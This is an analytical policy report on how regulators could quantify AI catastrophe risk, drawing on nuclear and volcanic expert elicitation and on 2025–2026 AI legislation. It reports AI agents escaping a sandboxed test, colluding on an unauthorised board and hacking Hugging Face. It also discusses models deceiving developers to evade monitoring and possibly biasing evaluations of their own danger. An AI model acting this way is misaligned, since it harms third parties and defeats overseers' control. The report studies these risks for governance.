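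Other people in AI safety have criticised his question too. It isn't clear whose policy the question refers to, or whether that government could enforce it. Several measures might be sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone. The word "prevent" is also ambiguous. No policy removes the risk completely, so one person may have in mind a remaining chance of 1 percent and another 50 percent. Some researchers also say they can't plan without estimates, because to choose between two safeguards they need at least a rough idea of how likely an AI takeover would be under each.

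One proposed compromise is to ask separately for the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods, and for the overall chance of doom. The first figure reflects how dangerous the technology is, while the second also depends on how well people will respond. The drawback of this approach is that developers may well use different methods by the time they can build superintelligence.

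Yudkowsky's question is more useful to a regulator than p(doom) because the answer is something a government could do. Regulators would still need estimates, though, since an agency may have to choose between two policies that would each reduce the danger without ending it.

### Expert judgement about reactors and volcanoes

Regulators don't always demand as firm a basis as Narayanan and Kapoor do. US nuclear agencies, for example, have built expert judgement into official risk assessments. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of existential hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, and found that each method of producing them had advantages.

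In December 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. The engineers had failure records for pumps, valves and diesel generators. They had much less evidence about what happens after a core melts, such as how much pressure would build up in the containment building when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel. Reviewers had criticised how a 1987 draft handled judgements on such points, so the NRC recruited panels of outside specialists for the final version.

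The specialists received training in stating probabilities, studied the existing experiments and computer simulations, and discussed each issue as a group. Interviewers then questioned each specialist separately. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) describes such interviews, usually face to face, as the traditional form of expert elicitation. The NRC's analysts weighted the experts' answers equally, fed the results into a model of the plant, and ran the model many times with different values.

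For accidents that began inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the average core damage frequency was about 1 in 25,000 a year, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 7,700. The top of that range is about 20 times the bottom. Even among the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, estimates differed by a factor of 48. More importantly, each reactor expert judged only a physical process that they had studied, and the model combined their answers to produce the final number.

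The volcanic hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, dealt with an even rarer event. Small volcanoes had erupted in the area over the past few million years, most recently about 80,000 years ago. In 1995 and 1996 the US Department of Energy asked ten earth scientists to estimate the chance that molten rock would rise through the repository. They examined the same dated volcanoes and debated one another's models in workshops, then each gave a range of probabilities. Their combined average was about 1 in 67 million a year, with a 90 percent range from roughly 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million.

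US rules allowed the department to leave an event out of its safety analysis if its chance was below 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million a year. The experts' average was slightly above this cut-off, so the department had to analyze what an eruption would do and how much radiation people might receive. Their range extended well above and below the cut-off, and a somewhat different panel could have put the average below it. The rule could still work because exceeding the cut-off only required more analysis. A regulator can tolerate much more doubt about a number that triggers a study than about one that shuts a project down. The government later stopped funding the repository for political reasons, and it never opened.

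The NRC's 1996 guidance for the waste programme accepted expert elicitation where data were not reasonably obtainable, but not as a substitute for evidence that the applicant could collect. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't rely on experts' estimates of how often its system disobeys instructions if the developer could measure this by testing.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

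Both nuclear studies treated their experts as equally reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that instead tests how reliable each one is. Each expert first answers test questions from the relevant field whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should be below the low value 5 percent of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5 percent of the time.

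With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore see about one true answer below the range, nine in the lower part, nine in the upper part and one above. An expert who matches these proportions scores 1. Suppose another expert's ranges are too narrow, so that four answers fall below them, six in each part and four above. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the score is 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how precise the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts below a minimum score get no weight.

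Scientists have used the method since the 1990s to advise the authorities in Montserrat, a Caribbean island where a volcano began erupting in 1995. The test questions and the real ones there concern the same kind of physical process.

The tournament found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risk. It would be easy to write short-term questions to test AI experts, such as how a model will score on a new benchmark or how many serious incidents companies will report next year. But if the finding holds, weighting experts by their scores would remove some bad forecasters from both sides and leave the disagreement about as wide as before. Only 38 questions had been resolved, and few of them concerned dangerous behaviour by AI systems, so better-chosen questions might do more to narrow it.

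### What an AI estimate would need

The table compares the nuclear studies with a typical p(doom) figure and with recent models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

| | NUREG-1150 | Yucca Mountain | Typical p(doom) | AI cyberattack models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Severe accident at a named plant | Molten rock rising through one site | "Doom" from any AI | Damage from chosen types of attack |
| What experts judged | Poorly understood steps in an accident | Rate and location of eruptions | The final answer | How much AI helps at each step |
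| Main evidence | Failure records, experiments, simulations | Dated volcanoes nearby | Arguments and analogies | Incident data and benchmark scores |
| Link to a decision | Compared with the NRC's safety goals | Cut-off for further analysis | None | Proposed triggers for audits or pauses |

An AI risk estimate that a regulator could use would have to concern a particular system, released under particular conditions, over a stated period. Analysts would break the path to disaster into steps and test those they could. They would ask experts only about the remaining steps, and publish each expert's reasoning and range so that critics could challenge one step without rejecting the whole estimate. The regulator would also have to say beforehand what it would do in response to a given result.

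Nobody can yet list what analysts would need to measure to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, but they could do this for narrower risks. If a company wanted to release a model that could help criminals attack a power grid, analysts could count existing attempts, measure how much the model improves a novice's success at each stage, and ask grid engineers how long the power would stay off. A second team could repeat the work, as it could for the chemical works at Canvey Island.

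### AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

The best-developed risk models concern crime and terrorism, especially cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the field after a workshop with 22 experts. In Murray and colleagues' 2025 method, analysts choose representative combinations of attacker, target and technique, and use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen and succeed without AI. Experts then judge how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each step. A computer simulates the attack many times, using values drawn from the experts' ranges, to produce a range for yearly damage.

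Jackson's own group uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. The network can include both attacks and defences. It gives the probability that a threat crosses a set threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in release. But a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving their systems after an attack and criminals changing tactics in response.

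Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack has four steps, and AI gives a beginner a 50 percent chance at each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. But a system that can write malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step always meant success at the others, the whole attack would succeed 50 percent of the time. Modelling these connections properly takes more data than anyone has, since even ten factors form 45 pairs.

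The models are also incomplete. Analysts can study only a few of a vast number of scenarios, so many results may be closer to a minimum than to a full estimate. A regulator could use such a result to show that a system was too dangerous, since any missing scenarios would only add to the risk, but not to show that it was safe. Licensing requires proof of safety, so these models would be least useful to licensing regulators, which have the most power to stop a developer.

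Nobody can check the models against the disasters they are meant to prevent, because those haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of the models and checking whether the conclusions hold when the inputs change. They also favour running several models side by side, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but still show that the same one of three safeguards would reduce it most. A regulator could then choose a safeguard, but couldn't decide whether the system had met a numerical limit.

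Experts in both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have asked AI systems to answer in their place. In some studies, the systems' answers were close to people's. But a very capable system might be estimating its own danger, and if it could tell it was being evaluated, its answers might be biased in ways nobody could detect.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to model. Cybersecurity analysts have a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, compiled from real attacks, but researchers on loss of control have no such catalogue and no past cases to build one from. Many of the highest p(doom) figures depend on this risk, so a regulator would most need models to replace personal judgement about loss of control, and that is where the models are weakest.

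## What has prompted governments to act on AI, and what triggers do their rules use?

In 2023, prominent researchers gave a 5 to 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and governments passed little binding law in response. Similar figures got a much stronger reaction in 2026. By then, AI systems had broken into real companies' computers, staff still working at an AI company had endorsed the warnings, and voters had turned against data centres. Members of Congress who proposed new rules cited the incidents and experts' warnings, but their main statements gave no probability. The rules mostly define how many deaths make a catastrophe, but not how likely one has to be before somebody must act.

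### Warnings without much law, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Governments paid attention at first. World leaders sent representatives to a summit on AI safety, and OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But international meetings later turned to investment and adoption, and the US government began to oppose states that tried to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

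In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis quotes his message, in which he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical study of what AI systems could do. Another Assembly analysis, from 2025, described the risks from frontier models as "speculative and remote" but possibly existential, and raised the question of how legislators should weigh them. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53.

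Much of the debate in Congress was about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The vote left state laws in place but created no federal rules.

### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack computer systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to that announcement. The shift was most obvious among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. Around the start of June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page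 draft law (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Later, in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

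Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

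In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed the warning and put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

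Several groups of senators were soon promoting AI bills. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Another group was negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 23 September, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

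None of this produced a floor vote. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for any of the three Senate bills then under discussion. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

The White House moved faster, but through voluntary commitments, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use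 Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting.

By then, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) welcomed them in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a sign that vague statements had turned into concrete legal text. As of early December, none had become law.

### Did the number make the difference?

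Hinton and Hubinger gave nearly the same figure three years apart, with very different effects, so the size of the number can't explain the change by itself. Hubinger's estimate may have had more effect because it covered only the next decade and because he still worked for one of the companies he was warning about, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider or a disgruntled former employee.

But earlier warnings from insiders had not led to a comparable response in Congress. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, posting that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg puts the post's views at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, and his statement got about a million views in two days.

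Politicians' own explanations give more weight to what AI systems had done. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), California senator Adam Schiff cites both warnings from experts and executives and developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, one of the three main bills, made the same two points in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Neither she nor her co-sponsors gave a probability.

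Campaigners also cited incidents rather than a probability. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts warranted a strong response. Their letter calls the risks "substantial" and "plausibly existential" but gives no probability. One signatory, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had publicly estimated a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Presumably the organisers thought a break-in would persuade senators more than an estimate like his.

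A politician may be influenced by a number without repeating it. In 1976, President Ford never heard the experts' odds, only a phrase that stood in for them, and "warnings from experts" may have replaced a probability in the same way in 2026. Still, if the probability itself had persuaded people, someone trying to persuade the Senate would probably have cited it.

The incidents were also actual cases of losing control over AI, which no estimate could provide. In 2025, a legislator could still call that risk speculative, but after July 2026 it had happened in a test, with a real company as the victim. However, nobody died, and a break-in during a hacking test is weak evidence about the chance of extinction. It shows that agents will sometimes ignore the limits people set for them, which is only one step in most accounts of how AI could kill everyone.

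The incidents can only partly explain the government's actions, because the administration's attitude had already changed and the FRONTIER Act had its first draft before they happened. The earlier cause seems to have been the announcement of Mythos, which showed officials what a model could do to their computer systems without their needing an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

### Anger over data centres and a wave of attention

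Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's warning also reached a public that was already annoyed with AI companies. Three polling and tracking organisations found that opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from around the time of Coxon's post, 64 percent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

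This helps to explain why senators of both parties were willing to criticise a rich industry, but not what they proposed. The main bills are about testing and blocking dangerous models, which would not lower electricity bills.

Another possibility is that attention drew more attention, a process the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge a claim partly by how often they hear it, so each repetition makes it seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a small accident, such as which accounts shared a post first, can start it. That would explain why Coxon's message got 100 million views and Leike's very similar one got 6.1 million.

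But a cascade in September can't have caused the June draft or the July bills. The strongest bills appeared in November and December, when a reaction based only on attention should have been fading. That timing is only modest evidence against the cascade, because legislators may have needed two months to write the bills.

Voters' fear of extinction was probably not the main pressure on governments. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about a catastrophe, but people were much more concerned about immediate harms throughout. Similarly, in the 2026 poll of US voters, few of those who expected extinction ranked AI among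 their most important issues. Politicians seeking votes would have more reason to talk about hacked companies than about human extinction.

Several of these causes probably acted together. Mythos and the break-ins gave officials evidence they could point to, public anger made it politically easier to act on that evidence, and the insiders' statements in September drew intense attention to the subject for a few weeks. All of this happened within about six months, so nobody can separate the effects with any confidence. The governments' responses so far, voluntary commitments and unpassed bills, also required far less of them than closing a factory or halting a project would.

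### "Foreseeable and material": the state laws

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Other legislators have copied this definition.

HSE's guideline for British chemical sites also uses a figure of 50 deaths, and it limits accidents of that size to once in 5,000 years. California chose almost the same severity but left out the frequency. "Material" presumably excludes a chance of 1 in a billion and includes a chance of 1 in 20, but the law sets no cutoff between them. The US Supreme Court left a similar gap in the Benzene case.

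The gap matters less than it might, because SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must include thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous abilities, but each developer chooses its own. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

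The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. This was the second time that a state legislature had voted to forbid an "unreasonable" level of risk and the governor had insisted on something weaker. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

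### Risk acceptance criteria in Europe

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a system of risk thresholds. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk from its most capable models. It must also decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, justify that decision, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable.

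However, the code doesn't set the level of acceptable risk or require companies to state one in numbers. A company may express its risk estimate as a percentage range and a sum of money, or as a word such as "moderate". Its acceptance criteria must use tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include risk estimates. Two companies could therefore sign the code and accept very different levels of risk, and a reader might not be able to tell which was more cautious.

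The code does require a safety margin to allow for testing errors and for abilities that evaluators missed. Starr's 1981 proposal for reactors had a similar margin, but he could specify its size because he had a number to start from.

### The three bills in Congress

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes. It adds a test under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The definition sets no limit on the probability of catastrophe.

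This is a cost-benefit test with no upper limit on the risk. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save an expected 10,000 lives, but has a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected deaths are 8,000, fewer than the lives saved, so the model passes. If regulators extended HSE's line for industrial accidents to 8 billion deaths, the same model would fail by a factor of about a million. The July wording would allow a chance of extinction in exchange for better medicine, though members of Congress may not have intended that.

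The test also needs a defensible probability. Under the bill, companies called independent verification organisations would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods to get a licence from the Commerce Department, and could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Private evaluators would therefore have to answer the hardest question, how likely a catastrophe is. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe.

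For emergencies, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. On a literal reading, a model that now poses a small but material chance of disaster would qualify, even if no disaster was about to happen. A court might well read the power more narrowly.

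Other triggers in the bill don't need a probability. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only one requires anyone to have been harmed. The others are the theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases the danger. Most of these are events that an investigator can verify, which makes them much easier to apply than a forecast.

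Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act by early December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. His bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does with aircraft and reactors.

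Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Drafted by two Democrats and a Republican, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet safety standards the government would write later. In an emergency, which Jacobs describes as "a serious and immediate danger", the Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

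The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other input goes into them. This trigger is unusual because regulators don't normally limit how quickly an industry's products get better. The reasoning is that if AI systems start to develop their own successors, their abilities could improve too fast for any test to keep up, so officials need a limit that applies before anyone can measure the danger. CAISI would still have to choose a maximum speed, and no existing industry has a comparable figure it could start from.

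### The numbers that the rules do contain

The bills' many numerical thresholds measure the size of models and developers. The July FRONTIER Act classifies a model as "frontier" if a developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The bill's lightest duties apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The heaviest apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft largely matched the state laws in its computing threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk.

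Lawmakers like these figures because companies can't easily dispute them, but the figures are poor measures of danger. As developers find more efficient methods, a smaller training run may produce the same dangerous ability. The July bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a small, dangerous model could stay outside the law. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ in a policy framework that June, and suggested that governments might later add a threshold based on capabilities.

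Anthropic's proposal also uses the word "significant", which was central to the Benzene case, without defining it. An agency could act if an evaluation found that a company's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. One of the proposal's suggested protections against overreach would stop the agency from relying on its own view of the risk, so the developer or an outside evaluator would have to make the finding, whereas OSHA had the power to make its own.

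Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, first introduced in 2025, would have the government measure likelihood directly. The Energy Department would run tests to examine how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, including loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that future regulation should rest on empirical testing. But a laboratory test can show how often a model tries to escape under certain conditions, and that is very different from the yearly chance that an escaped model kills 50 people.

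| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | "Foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm; serious incidents | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Similar to California's | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Risk above the developer's acceptance criteria | The developer, with reasons |
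| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Catastrophic risk that outweighs benefits; "imminent" risk; incidents | Licensed private evaluators and the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Any release of an advanced model | The government, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Failure to meet safety standards; serious and immediate danger | The government |

A trigger also needs a clear definition and staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a similar set of proposals from OpenAI in June for leaving "severe risk" undefined, when there was no agreed way to measure a loss of control. It added that a check before release would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model.

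### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies had been using their own triggers since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy that named dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model would need once it had them. OpenAI's policy, for example, has a "High" level for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and a "Critical" level above it.

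These thresholds can take effect even when testers aren't sure a model has reached them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security and filters to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for weapons. The decision did not require calculating the probability of an attack. In effect, the company had taken on the burden of showing that the model was below the threshold.

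But a capability threshold doesn't show why a given ability is too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk of harm is too much, then use that limit to choose which abilities need safeguards. This gives the company a principled reason for its choices. It then makes everyday decisions by testing for those abilities, which it can measure.

Suppose a government will let a model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 50 or more people. Suppose also that ten people a year seriously attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Together they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The model can therefore double each person's chance without breaking the limit:

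10 × (2/100,000 − 1/100,000) = 1/10,000

The capability threshold is then a doubling of a novice's success rate, which researchers can test for in a controlled trial of the harmless steps. But if 100 people a year make the attempt, the threshold falls to a 10 percent increase in each person's chance of success. The threshold is therefore only as accurate as the guess about the number of attackers. An advantage of this method is that critics can see and challenge that guess, whereas a bare statement that a model must not give "meaningful help" leaves the guess unstated.

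Koessler and colleagues think governments, rather than companies, should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that the thresholds should guide decisions more directly if estimates become more reliable. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly take the second half of this approach without the first. The July FRONTIER Act even calls the criteria a developer uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability "risk thresholds".

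### Should AI borrow its limits from reactors and aircraft?

AI would be hard to check against a risk limit copied from another industry, which is the main objection to supplying the missing number in this way, though it would be the simplest. Engineers can check a reactor or an aircraft against its limit using records of past failures, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and its developers can't list the parts whose failure would cause one.

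Choosing a unit for an AI risk limit is also hard. The aviation limit is one catastrophe in a billion hours of operation for each dangerous type of failure. If a model runs all year as a million simultaneous copies and regulators count the hours of every copy, it runs for nearly nine billion hours, and the limit would allow about nine catastrophes a year. If they count the model as one system, it runs for 8,760 hours, and the limit would allow one catastrophe in about 114,000 years. Aviation practice doesn't show which count is right, because a thousand airliners don't all make the same mistake on the same day, as copies of a model might.

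Deliberate attacks are another difficulty. The NRC left sabotage out of its trial safety goals, but many of the AI dangers that worry officials most involve criminals and hostile states.

Khlaaf and West are more worried that AI won't be held to the limits that other industries face. They argue that AI companies and safety groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms, and have used speculative dangers and talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards, particularly for military uses. Their argument has some merit, because the difficulty of measuring a risk is a poor reason to allow more of it, and a company that can't meet an aviation standard has an obvious interest in saying that the standard doesn't apply.

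Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of a limit. How much extra risk of death people should have to bear doesn't depend much on whether a reactor or a computer program causes it, so a regulator could reasonably start from HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year. But the unit doesn't transfer to AI, and neither does the evidence a company can use to show that it complies. Until someone works those out, a borrowed limit could help show how far AI might be from other industries' standards, but it couldn't be used to certify a particular model.

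### A second opinion on a "low" risk

Anthropic, which publishes risk reports, claimed that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR published an outside review of that claim on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mostly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

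So METR agreed with the estimate but rejected much of the evidence for it. Under a law that required an agency to prove a significant risk, as OSHA must, Anthropic could carry on, because neither the company nor METR had found one. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, an official could use the same review to refuse approval, because the company hadn't shown that its model was safe.

METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the estimate of low risk doesn't carry over to the developer's next, more capable model, which in 2026 could be released within months. A capability threshold would be the natural trigger for a new assessment, if testers could tell when a model had crossed it.
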